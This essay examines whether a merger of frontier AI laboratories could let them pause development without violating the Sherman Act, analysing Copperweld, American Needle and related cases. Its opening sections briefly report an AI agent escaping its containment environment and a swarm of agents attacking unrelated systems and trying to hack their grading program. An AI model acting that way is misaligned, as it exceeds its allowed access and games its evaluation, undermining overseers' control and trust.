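# Single-entity doctrine and a merged frontier AI developer: would a pause still be an agreement between rivals?

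## Why a merger of AI laboratories is discussed as a way to pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a United States antitrust statute of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement needs at least two independent parties. Under the single-entity doctrine, courts treat some legally separate persons, such as a corporation and its wholly owned subsidiary, as one actor, so they cannot conspire with one another. If they decide together to cut production, Section 1 does not apply, but two competitors who did the same might commit a crime.

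In 2026, the heads of leading AI companies said publicly that the technology was advancing faster than they were comfortable with and that they would rather slow down together than alone. Antitrust law stood in the way. If the companies put their computing power and model training into one jointly controlled entity, that entity could decide on its own to slow down. The Supreme Court's cases only partly settle whether a court would treat it as one firm under the single-entity doctrine or as a group of rivals sharing a name.

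### The cost of stopping alone

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them. Training takes large clusters of specialised chips (GPUs), which the companies pay for with revenue from earlier models and with investors' money. A developer that stops training for half a year must still pay for the chips while its customers try a competitor's newer model.

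Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* why this condition matters. Anthropic's research institute conceded that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else, and it warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that continuing is the responsible choice. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all laboratories to suspend training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory stopped.

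Companies have since slowed down on their own for short periods. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. In a November post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the halt came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They proposed that all laboratories accept shared limits on capability so that cautious ones do not fall behind, but they did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check compliance. A July letter from laboratory staff was vaguer. Its signatories thought the world lacked the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them (Fortune, 2026).

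### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for it. First, since about that summer AI systems had been doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this process could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more skilled swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

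Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. The first step of his plan, to which Anthropic committed immediately, gives a team of outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The second step raises the antitrust problem, because frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of this coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

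He wrote that coordinating on pace would need a specific kind of support, an antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Both remarks soon appeared in a consumer lawsuit accusing four developers of an illegal agreement to slow down, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. AI companies did approach Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt by incumbents to protect their position. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies on how far safety cooperation may go.

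Amodei's second essay, which he published on 30 November, leans less on agreement among companies. In it Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states must not get there first and since he thinks safe development is possible. What he wants is legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, summarises the five elements, which would bind only companies at or near the frontier:

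- a risk assessment each time a frontier model starts training or internal use;
- testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and internal training;
- embedded evaluators, as in the September plan;
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to build the next one;
- capability thresholds that block training or deployment where safety and security have not kept up.

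Anthropic will also, on its own, wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and the AI race. Parekh also reports Amodei's remark that six weeks is a lot when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

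Neither measure in the November essay conflicts with Section 1. A company that waits 14 days on its own initiative has not agreed with anyone, and, as Felstead notes, companies that obey the same binding statute are not conspiring. But Congress has passed no such statute, and Anthropic's self-imposed wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei would impose on everyone. The companies could agree among themselves to wait longer, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement.

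Amodei rejects a pause and advocates pacing. That distinction matters little under Section 1, because competitors restrict output whether they agree to produce less or to produce nothing. For legal purposes, a pause is any decision to stop or slow the training or release of more capable AI models, so the term includes Amodei's pacing.

### Altman's three outcomes

In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the industry might develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without disaster. The Information first reported the meeting on 19 October, in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Its reporters relied on two people who knew what he had said, according to *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The Huxiu article also stresses that his remarks were internal and not official strategy.

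One outcome is an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would remain separate and keep competing, but under inspection and common safety rules. Altman and two colleagues proposed such an agency in 2023.

Sam Altman called one of his three AI endgames the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) describes a plan in which the main laboratories would merge, or would channel their research through a single consortium that supplies models to the participating countries.

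In the remaining outcome, the "Eliezer plan", one developer is first to build AI that can improve itself, grows rich from it, and uses the money to cut every competitor off from computing power ("melt everyone else's GPUs"). The name refers to the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2022 used burning all GPUs to illustrate how drastic an intervention might have to be, but wrote at the time that he did not advocate it.

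Altman reportedly leaned towards the international agency and called the single-winner outcome terrible. He said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote and could not give up ground to its competitors in the meantime. He acknowledged, however, that both the agency and the merger require large-scale coordination among companies or governments.

The merger idea is older than the meeting. Sina (新浪网), in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局* (2026), traces it to Hassabis's suggestion, about ten years ago, of a jointly governed laboratory like CERN, the particle-physics centre that European states founded in 1954. The comparison is loose, because CERN's member states share the cost of very expensive machines and none had to merge a competing business into the laboratory to join. No company has agreed to merge with another, and Hassabis himself now asks for much less. In July 2026 he proposed a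 standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American securities brokers, to which companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

Sina cites two further precedents, both from OpenAI's history. In its 2018 charter, the company said it feared that the last stage of the race to artificial general intelligence would leave no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to the goal first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. For antitrust purposes, OpenAI would be acting alone if it simply withdrew from the race, but arranging with the leader when to withdraw and what help to give would be an agreement with a competitor. The second precedent dates from November 2023, when OpenAI's board, after dismissing Altman, approached Amodei about replacing him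 and about merging the two companies. Amodei declined both.

Merging appeals to people who want a pause because a developer that has joined with its rivals need not fear that they will overtake it when it slows down. Huxiu questions who would run the merged company, since OpenAI would be unlikely to accept Google's leadership, or Google OpenAI's, and the struggle for control might continue inside it. Much of the legal analysis also depends on who controls the company, because courts look at whether the people making decisions still have separate interests.

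### The statutes and the two standards of judgment

Section 1 covers "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. Two petrol stations that agree on a price violate it. Section 1 applies only to concerted action, which is conduct that joins separate economic decision-makers. It never covers unilateral conduct, which is the conduct of a single decision-maker, however harmful that conduct may be.

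Other provisions cover part of what Section 1 leaves out. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolization and attempts and conspiracies to monopolize, and it applies to a firm acting alone. A dominant AI developer that bought up the supply of chips to keep them from its competitors, which is roughly Altman's "Eliezer plan", would risk a Section 2 case. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. If the only two hospitals in a town propose to merge, the government can go to court under Section 7 before any prices change.

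Courts use two main standards under Section 1. Under the per se rule, they condemn a type of agreement without inquiring into its effects or the parties' reasons, so two bakeries that fix the price of bread lose even if the price was fair. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, as they would if two drug makers shared a laboratory to develop a medicine that neither could manage alone. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that price-fixing and output limits among competitors ordinarily fall under the per se rule. But in that case, which concerned limits on televised college football, the Court applied the rule of reason, reasoning that a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams, and still held the limits unlawful.

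A coordinated pause looks, in form, like an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead tests this on a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, the others are notified and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds. If each laboratory decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure alone, the legal risk is small. The risk is larger if each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, because one company's failed test then restricts another company's output. A formal agreement to pause risks condemnation per se. Felstead observes that an effective pause relies on commitment, notice, verification and penalties for defection, and that a plaintiff would use these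 same features to prove the agreement.

The rule of reason doesn't reliably protect an agreement to pause either. Courts applying it consider benefits to competition, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself endangers public safety. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic, but a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation and end in triple damages.

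### Four designs for a pooled developer

This literature mentions pooling mostly in passing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists it with joint safety testing and information sharing as a form of cooperation that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter. Pooling can mean anything from a promise to a takeover, and four designs illustrate this range. In designs that create a joint company, "owners" means the companies that hold shares in it.

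1. Contract pool. The companies stay separate and promise to follow a joint decision on pauses. A committee with a seat for each company could announce that nobody trains a larger model before June, and each would still own its chips, employ its researchers and sell its own products.
2. Shared laboratory. One jointly owned entity trains the frontier models, and its owners sell competing products built on them. OpenAI and Google would offer rival assistants that run on the same underlying model.
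3. Full contribution. The owners hand over all frontier training and all sales of frontier models, and keep only their shares and unrelated businesses. Google would still sell advertising, but it would have no frontier model of its own to train or sell.
4. Full merger. The companies become one firm, with one set of shareholders and one management.

Press reports of Altman's "Demis plan" do not specify which of these arrangements it would use. If the laboratories "merge", that would presumably be a full merger. If they route their research through one body, that could be a shared laboratory or a full contribution, depending on who deals with the customers afterwards, which the reports also leave unclear.

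The more integrated designs are attractive because they would make a pause a matter of ordinary management. A board would set the date and an executive would switch off the training run, with no rival inside the arrangement to notify or punish. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under Section 1, and in *American Needle* (2010) that a jointly owned company can still be a group of rivals. The argument for a merged developer is that it would be a single entity, as in *Copperweld*, and so could not conspire with itself. Its pause would then be unilateral conduct outside Section 1, however much output it withheld and whatever its reasons.

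## Copperweld: why a parent and its subsidiary cannot conspire

Before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Copperweld Corp. et al. v. Independence Tube Corp* (1984), a company that bought its competitors and kept them as subsidiaries could face a conspiracy claim for coordinating them. Under that rule, a plaintiff could have accused a merged AI developer of conspiring with its own laboratories if each remained a separate corporation. Whether a merged developer's pause counts as unilateral conduct depends on the Court's reasons for abandoning the rule, which fit some kinds of merged company better than others.

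### The intra-enterprise conspiracy doctrine

Under the older rule, called the intra-enterprise conspiracy doctrine, two corporations with the same owner could still conspire with each other in violation of Section 1. The doctrine grew out of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Yellow Cab Co. et al* (1947). From 1929 Morris Markin, who controlled the taxi manufacturer Checker, bought up cab operators in four cities. The government alleged that he made them buy only Checker's cabs, which shut other manufacturers out of 86% of the market in Chicago, 100% in Pittsburgh, 58% in Minneapolis and 15% in New York. The operators allegedly overpaid for their cabs, at passengers' expense.

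Markin's companies replied that they were one integrated enterprise. The Court answered that a conspiracy among companies "affiliated or integrated under common ownership" could restrain trade unreasonably as readily as one among independent companies. But it stressed the allegation that Markin had built the group by "deliberate, calculated purchase for control", which made the purchases part of the alleged offence. The case could therefore mean that affiliates can always conspire, or only that companies gain no protection from merging if they merge to restrain trade.

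The U.S. Supreme Court soon took the broader view in *Kiefer-Stewart Co. v. Seagram & Sons* (1951). Two affiliated liquor companies, Seagram and Calvert, had refused to supply an Indiana wholesaler that would not accept their ceiling on resale prices. Nobody challenged how the two had come under one owner, but the Court still held that they had conspired. It cited *Yellow Cab* and added that the rule was "especially applicable" to affiliates that "hold themselves out as competitors".

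This made liability depend on legal form. Courts generally agreed that a corporation cannot conspire with its own unincorporated divisions, which have no separate legal existence. A company could therefore coordinate the prices of two whisky brands if it ran them as divisions, but risked triple damages if it ran them as subsidiaries. After *Kiefer-Stewart*, Seagram converted its subsidiaries into divisions. A distributor sued it anyway, and in *Hawaiian Oke & Liquors, Ltd. v. Joseph E. Seagram & Sons, Inc.* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii told the jury to treat each division as a separate corporation. The federal appeals court disagreed in 1969.

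A parent and its subsidiary could still be held liable for conspiring with each other, but by the early 1980s the appeals courts disagreed about when. The United States, joined by the Federal Trade Commission, described the split in a 1983 brief supporting Copperweld. Two regional courts held that a parent could always conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary. Three others let the jury decide how separately the two companies had operated, based on factors such as their offices, staff, accounts and policymaking. The government complained that a firm could hardly tell in advance how much independence it could give a subsidiary before risking liability.

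### A delayed tubing mill

Copperweld bought Regal Tube, a Chicago manufacturer of structural steel tubing, in 1972. The seller, Lear Siegler, had run Regal as an unincorporated division and promised not to compete with it for five years. Copperweld put the business into a new corporation and kept all the shares. David Grohne, a former president of the Regal division, had become a corporate officer of Lear Siegler shortly before the sale. While still working there, he founded Independence Tube to compete with Regal and ordered a tubing mill from the Yoder Company.

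Copperweld's lawyer advised that Lear Siegler's promise did not bind Grohne, although a court might stop him from using Regal's trade secrets. The lawyer also supplied a letter to send to anyone who dealt with Grohne, warning that Copperweld would take all necessary steps to protect its rights. Yoder accepted Grohne's order on 19 February 1973, received the letter, and cancelled two days later. Another supplier delivered a mill despite receiving the same warning, but Independence opened nine months late. Copperweld also contacted banks that were considering loans to the new company, and Copperweld, Regal or both approached its prospective landlords, suppliers and customers.

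Independence sued in 1976. It dropped a Section 2 claim before trial, so its antitrust case depended on proving a conspiracy. The jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired and that Yoder had not joined them, which left a parent and its subsidiary as the only conspirators. It set damages at $2,499,009, which the court tripled to $7,497,027. The appeals court doubted the wisdom of holding a parent and its subsidiary liable for conspiring with each other, but it affirmed because there was evidence that Regal ran much like a separate company. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three.

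### Why coordination inside a firm is different

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority, began by explaining why a firm acting alone violates the Sherman Act only if it monopolizes or threatens to. Congress was lenient toward firms acting alone because hard competition can look like a restraint of trade. When an efficient firm takes customers from an inefficient one, the inefficient firm becomes less able to compete, but consumers are better off. If judges could review every such act for reasonableness, firms would compete less aggressively.

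Agreements are riskier than one firm acting alone because two firms that used to pursue their own interests now act together, and the market loses some of what Burger called its "independent centers of decisionmaking". The economic power behind one course of action suddenly grows, and fewer firms are left to try a different one. This can harm customers long before any firm is close to a monopoly, so Section 1 does not require proof that a monopoly is near.

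Burger then asked which kinds of coordination combine power that was previously separate. Two executives who set their employer's prices do not, because neither had a separate business. The same is true of a corporation and its division. A wholly owned subsidiary, unlike a division, is a separate legal entity, but all its profits belong to the parent, which can take control at any time. Parent and subsidiary therefore have what Burger called "a complete unity of interest", and he compared them to a team of horses with a single driver. If they "agree" on a plan, no independent source of power disappears.

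Regal's history supported Burger's argument. It had been a division of Lear Siegler for four years before becoming a subsidiary of Copperweld, and nothing in the record suggested that incorporation had made it more dangerous to competitors. Companies incorporate subsidiaries for reasons such as lowering taxes, simplifying regulatory filings or satisfying lenders who want to finance only one part of the business. Burger saw no point in a rule that would push them to use divisions instead.

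He also rejected the factors the jury had considered. Separate offices, officers and bank accounts reflect how a parent has chosen to organise itself, and do not give the subsidiary interests of its own. A merged AI developer's laboratories could therefore keep their names, buildings, research teams and considerable day-to-day independence without becoming separate actors under Section 1, as long as one parent wholly owned each of them.

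The earlier cases were harder to deal with. Burger thought *Kiefer-Stewart* could have come out the same way without the doctrine, since Seagram and Calvert might have conspired with other wholesalers that accepted their price ceiling. He read *Yellow Cab* as a case about unlawful acquisitions, and the Court overruled its precedents to the extent that they conflicted with its new holding. It is still true after *Copperweld*, as in *Yellow Cab*, that a pattern of acquisitions can itself be an illegal combination under Section 1, especially where the group's later conduct shows an anticompetitive purpose from the start. If laboratories merged in order to pause, a plaintiff could therefore cite the pause as evidence of why they had merged.

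### The gap between Sections 1 and 2

Suppose two manufacturers each have 20% of a market and agree to cut production by a tenth. Courts would ordinarily condemn the agreement per se. If the two had lawfully merged first, the new firm could order the same cut. Section 1 would not apply because only one firm had acted, and Section 2 would not apply unless the firm was a monopolist or threatened to become one. Customers would lose as much in either case. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged this "gap", conceding that one firm with the market power of two can restrain trade "to precisely the same extent".

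The majority accepted the gap mainly because of the statute's wording. It reasoned that if Congress had wanted to ban every unreasonable restraint, it would not have required a contract, combination or conspiracy in Section 1 and would not have needed Section 2. The majority also relied on Burger's opening policy argument that general review of single firms would discourage competition.

Burger also doubted that the gap was large. When one corporation acquires control of another, the acquisition can be challenged under Section 1 and under Section 7 of the Clayton Act. Afterwards the enlarged firm must still obey Section 2, as well as Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. Burger added that the Court would have reached all its past findings of antitrust liability without the old doctrine, and that the federal government had stopped relying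 on it. He expected the change to hurt mainly private plaintiffs who presented ordinary business torts as antitrust claims to triple their damages. Independence was arguably one of them, since the jury had separately found that Copperweld interfered with Independence's contract with Yoder, a tort under state law.

Those other statutes do not fill the whole gap. Section 2 does not reach a large firm that is far from being a monopoly, so merger review is the main protection against what such a firm might later do. For a pooled AI developer, the legal risk therefore shifts from the pause to the merger.

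### Stevens's objections

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. He agreed that a firm need not compete with itself, but thought the rule of reason already protected coordination that made a corporate group more efficient. In his view, the majority's blanket immunity also protected conduct that had nothing to do with efficiency, such as the letter to Yoder, which was meant to keep a new competitor out of the market. Stevens would have applied Section 1 when affiliates' restraint on outsiders was severe enough to affect competition in the whole market and had nothing to do with integrating their businesses.

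Stevens's historical argument concerned the trusts that gave antitrust law its name. These were groups of corporations under common trustees, and Senator John Sherman had told Congress that their sole object was to make competition impossible. Stevens found it anomalous that the corporate arrangements most like the original trusts should be the ones to escape Section 1. Burger replied that the speeches concerned combinations created to restrain trade, and that none dealt with the later conduct of companies whose affiliation had been lawful. Stevens answered that the senators had objected to what the trusts did as well as to how they arose, and that the majority's rule, if applied in 1890, would have put existing trusts beyond the reach of Section 1. This is a strong historical point, but it has less practical force now that the government can use Section 7 against such combinations as they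 form.

The majority and the dissent were closer on the economics than their tone suggests. Stevens argued that market power harms consumers however many firms hold it, and that a single firm may do more damage than a cartel because it "avoids the policing problems faced by cartels". A merged AI developer appeals to advocates of a pause for the same reason. The majority did not deny that a single firm can do equal harm, but objected that a test based on effects would apply Section 1 to any two employees who coordinated their work, and so erase the distinction Congress had drawn.

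Stevens himself accepted that a corporation cannot conspire with its divisions, so he had to explain why a subsidiary should be different. He suggested that warnings from two companies may frighten a supplier more than a warning from one, and that a parent might risk bankrupting a subsidiary in a price war when it could not take the same risk with a division. Such cases exist, but they are too few to justify treating every subsidiary as a potential conspirator.

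A merged developer's pause might have been lawful even under Stevens's approach. He wrote that restraints do not violate Section 1 if they act only on a parent or its subsidiary as a consequence of lawful integration. An order to stop the group's own training runs looks like such a restraint. A joint demand by its subsidiaries that chip makers stop supplying the remaining competitors would look much more like the letter to Yoder.

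Stevens later wrote the Court's opinion in *American Needle*. *American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay, 2019) recounts that by then he described the end of the old doctrine as evidence that the Court looks past corporate form to economic substance.

### Ownership, control and interest

*Copperweld* was an easy case in one respect, because Copperweld owned all of Regal, could give it any order, and kept all of its profits. One of these facts can be true without the others, though arguments about merged companies often treat them as one.

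Common ownership, where the same person or company holds shares in both businesses, proves little on its own. In *United States v. Citizens & Southern National Bank* (1975), a large bank owned 5% of several smaller ones, and state law prohibited it from owning more. The United States argued that the smaller banks made their decisions independently, because the large bank had no legal power to direct them.

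The power to control is the ability to dictate another company's decisions, whether or not the controlling company uses it. Unity of interest means that the companies gain and lose together, so neither has a reason to profit at the other's expense. It requires more than a shared goal. Every leading AI laboratory may sincerely want safe AI, yet each would still gain customers if the others slowed down more than it did. A common purpose among independent companies is part of the proof against them, since courts find a Section 1 conspiracy where separate parties have "a unity of purpose or a common design". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted those words in *Copperweld* to show that the idea of an agreement between a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary is empty, because the two always have a common purpose.

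A parent owns and controls its wholly owned subsidiary, and their interests align, though "complete" unity is an idealisation even here. Sagers (2009), in *Dagher, American Needle, and the Evolving Antitrust Theory of the Firm*, cites an appeals court that called a test of complete unity "silly", because parents and their wholly owned subsidiaries can have internal conflicts too. But those conflicts arise within an organisation whose profits all go to one owner.

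A 51% subsidiary is a harder case because the parent can normally choose the board, and so has control, but its interests differ from those of the minority shareholders. Suppose a decision would cost the subsidiary $10 million and earn the parent $6 million in another business. A parent that owned the whole subsidiary would refuse, because it would be $4 million worse off. A parent with 51% bears only $5.1 million of the subsidiary's loss and comes out $0.9 million ahead, while the minority shareholders lose $4.9 million.

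The United States had urged the Court to adopt a rule that would cover this case. It argued that corporations under common control have one decision-maker, who determines how far they compete, and suggested that courts might presume control wherever a parent owns more than half of the shares. The argument is persuasive where thousands of passive investors hold the other 49%, since none of them runs a competing business. It is much less persuasive where the minority shareholder is a rival AI laboratory, because an agreement between the two shareholders could join businesses that would otherwise compete.

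In a 50-50 venture, neither owner has control, because any important decision requires both companies' consent. Each owner bears half of the venture's losses but keeps all the profits of its separate business, so it will favour decisions that help that business. Burger's reasoning gives no basis for treating two such owners as one actor.

The U.S. Supreme Court had dealt with similar shareholdings in *Timken Roller Bearing Co. v. United States* (1951). Timken, an American manufacturer, had restrictive agreements with two foreign companies, in which it owned 30% and 50%. An individual named Dewar owned 24% of the first and 50% of the second, and Timken apparently needed his agreement to direct them. Burger distinguished the case in *Copperweld* partly because Timken did not control either company. Sagers infers that a shareholder without control can conspire with the company it partly owns,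 and he regards *Timken* as still at least nominally good law.

*Copperweld* settled only the case of full ownership. The Court expressly declined to consider under what circumstances, "if any", a parent may be liable for conspiring with an affiliate "it does not completely own". Its reasoning emphasized substance over form, so it could apply more widely than the holding. The Court left lower courts to decide how much more widely, as the Federalist Society's *West Virginia Court Expands Copperweld Doctrine* notes. Some of those courts have disregarded a shortfall from 100% ownership that they considered trivial, according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The Majority-Owned Venture*.

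## American Needle: why one joint company can still be a group of rivals

*Copperweld* left open how courts should treat a company with several owners. In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), 32 football teams that jointly owned a licensing company argued that they were a single actor under Section 1, as Copperweld and Regal had been. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, in an opinion by Justice Stevens, who had dissented in *Copperweld*. The decision is the main precedent against the idea that competitors can escape Section 1 by acting through a company they own together.

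### A licence for hats

The National Football League (NFL) is an unincorporated association of separately owned teams. Each team owns its name, colours, logo and trademarks. Until 1963, each team made its own deals with manufacturers that wanted to put its logo on caps and jerseys. The teams then formed National Football League Properties (NFL Properties) to license their trademarks. Most of the revenue went to charity or to the teams in equal shares. Teams could withdraw from the arrangement, and some had tried to.

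For 37 years NFL Properties licensed several manufacturers at once. American Needle, a hat maker, held one of these licences for more than 20 years. In December 2000 the teams voted to let NFL Properties grant exclusive licences. It invited bids, and Reebok won a ten-year exclusive licence to make NFL headwear. NFL Properties then declined to renew the licences of American Needle and the other hat makers.

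American Needle sued the league, NFL Properties, Reebok and 30 of the teams in December 2004. It claimed that the teams had violated Section 1 by conspiring to license a single hat maker, and Section 2 by monopolizing the market. The challenge was narrow, as the NFL later stressed in its brief to the Supreme Court. American Needle objected only to the choice of one hat maker instead of several. It did not object to the creation of NFL Properties or to its role as the teams' exclusive licensing agent, and it accepted that hat makers had to buy the rights to all the teams' logos as a package.

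### How the league won in the lower courts

The NFL asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that the teams, the league and NFL Properties were a single entity when they licensed trademarks. The district judge, James Moran, agreed, as did the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Judge Michael Kanne (2008), in *American Needle Inc. v. National Football League et al*, wrote for the appeals court that sports leagues are hard to classify because fans see one source of entertainment, while a player looking for a job sees many employers that hire and fire on their own. The court therefore took "one facet of a league at a time" and considered only licensing.

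American Needle argued that if the teams could compete with one another in licensing their logos, then each team controlled its own trademarks and they were not a single entity. Kanne thought this test came too close to requiring a complete unity of interest, a requirement his court had already rejected, so the possibility of competition among the teams did not settle whether they were a single entity.

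Kanne reasoned instead from how football is produced. No team can produce a game by itself, and he compared the suggestion that one could to a Zen riddle: "Who wins when a football team plays itself?" He concluded that a single source of economic power therefore controls the game's promotion, and that licensing logos is part of promoting it. He gave most weight to the teams' collective licensing of their trademarks since 1963.

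The Section 2 claim failed for the same reason. One firm that owns several trademarks may license them to one manufacturer or many, and the court allowed the teams to do the same.

This reasoning is weak in one respect, because Kanne moved from the game to its promotion, and from promotion to hats, without showing that cooperation was equally necessary at each stage. The Saints and the Colts need each other to play a game, but they could license their logos to different hat makers without changing anything on the field.

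### The NFL's argument

The NFL gave the Supreme Court a fuller version of the argument. It admitted that the teams were separate in form, but denied that they had ever been independent sources of economic power. The league decides where and when they play, by what rules, and who may buy a team. The teams share more than 80% of their revenue. In earlier cases, courts had refused to treat ventures among moving companies and among associations of estate agents as single entities. The NFL answered that members of those ventures could sell the same service on their own, while no team can sell league football without the others.

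The NFL argued similarly that a trademark such as a blue star on a silver background would be worth nothing if the Dallas Cowboys did not wear it in league games. The league must approve any change to a team's name or logo. When the Cleveland club moved to Baltimore, it had to leave the name "Browns" for a future team. On this view, every cap advertises the league, and choosing who makes the caps is an ordinary business decision. The NFL also relied on *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), in which the Court allowed a joint venture of two oil companies to set the prices of its own petrol.

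The NFL's best evidence was that the teams shared royalties equally. If a fan bought a Green Bay Packers cap, all 32 teams received the same share, so Green Bay had little reason to promote its own caps at the expense of Chicago's. This arrangement was a good deal closer to *Copperweld*'s unity of interest than most joint ventures are. The NFL also argued that some remaining disagreement shouldn't matter, since law partners have competing interests too and nobody treats their internal decisions as conspiracies.

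An NFL victory on these grounds might have helped joint ventures well beyond sport. The Congressional Research Service's *NFL, Member Teams Not a “Single Entity” Immune to Prosecution* describes the case as having the potential to upset decades of antitrust law.

### Separate decision-makers

Stevens wrote that a court must ask whether an agreement joins "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests". He called the usual question, whether the defendants are a single entity, "perhaps a misdescription", because it does not matter whether they share a name, belong to one corporation or seem like one firm. An agreement that joins separate actors "deprives the marketplace of independent centers of decisionmaking", and therefore of a diversity of business interests and of actual or potential competition. It counts as concerted action, and the court then decides whether it restrains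 trade unreasonably.

Because potential competition counts, American Needle did not have to show that the teams were competing for hat makers' business in 2000, only that they could have competed if they had not agreed to license together.

Under this test, several corporations may be one actor. Besides *Copperweld*, Stevens cited *Sunkist Growers v. Winckler & Smith* (1962), in which the same citrus farmers had organised into three cooperatives. The Court treated the three as one organisation because their separation had no economic significance.

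A single corporation can also be a means for several actors to coordinate. Stevens's main example was *United States v. Sealy* (1967). A group of mattress manufacturers controlled Sealy, Inc., which licensed the Sealy trademark to them and told each one where it could operate. Formally, a trademark owner was instructing its licensees, but the manufacturers were in fact dividing the country among themselves. The Court in *Sealy* looked to "the identity of the persons who act, rather than the label of their hats", and found that the company was an instrument of the manufacturers.

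The football teams were separate actors in this sense. Each has its own owners and managers, and one team can do well when others do not. They compete for fans, ticket revenue, players and coaching staff. Most relevant to the case, a hat maker could treat the Saints and the Colts as two possible suppliers of valuable trademarks, and go to the Colts if the Saints asked too much. Hat makers lost that choice once the teams agreed to license their trademarks only jointly and to a single manufacturer.

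The NFL had argued that licensing served the teams' common interest in promoting football. Stevens accepted that they had such an interest, but replied that illegal restraints often serve the parties' common interest at the expense of everyone else.

### When the joint company makes the decision

The teams also argued that forming NFL Properties was akin to a merger, so its decisions were those of one company. The U.S. Supreme Court found this a closer question, because NFL Properties was a separate corporation with its own management and the teams shared most of its revenue equally. The Court still held that Section 1 covered the company's decisions, at least those about marketing trademarks that the teams owned.

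Courts ordinarily treat a decision inside a firm as unilateral because they presume that the people making it are trying to maximise the firm's profits. Stevens explained that this presumption fails in rare cases, because those people may be acting on interests separate from the firm's. The firm may then be only "a formalistic shell for ongoing concerted action". He thought NFL Properties was such a case. The 32 teams made its licensing decisions, which in effect needed more than a bare majority, unlike typical shareholder decisions. Each team also still owned its trademarks and, without the agreement, could have licensed them as it liked.

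Team owners have separate interests when they vote on NFL Properties' policies because each team also earns profits outside the joint company, and the two sources of profit can conflict. Suppose a new policy would cost NFL Properties $3.2 million a year, or $100,000 for each team, but would earn one team an extra $500,000 in its own shops. That team would gain $400,000 overall and vote for the policy, even though the joint company would lose money. If enough owners have similar businesses outside the company, they may vote the same way.

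Such a conflict could arise in practice. The NFL's own brief disclosed that teams shared the licensing revenue but could sell merchandise bearing their logos and keep the retail mark-up. The Court did not discuss this. Stevens simply stated that the teams gained individual benefits from decisions they made for NFL Properties. This is the least developed part of the opinion.

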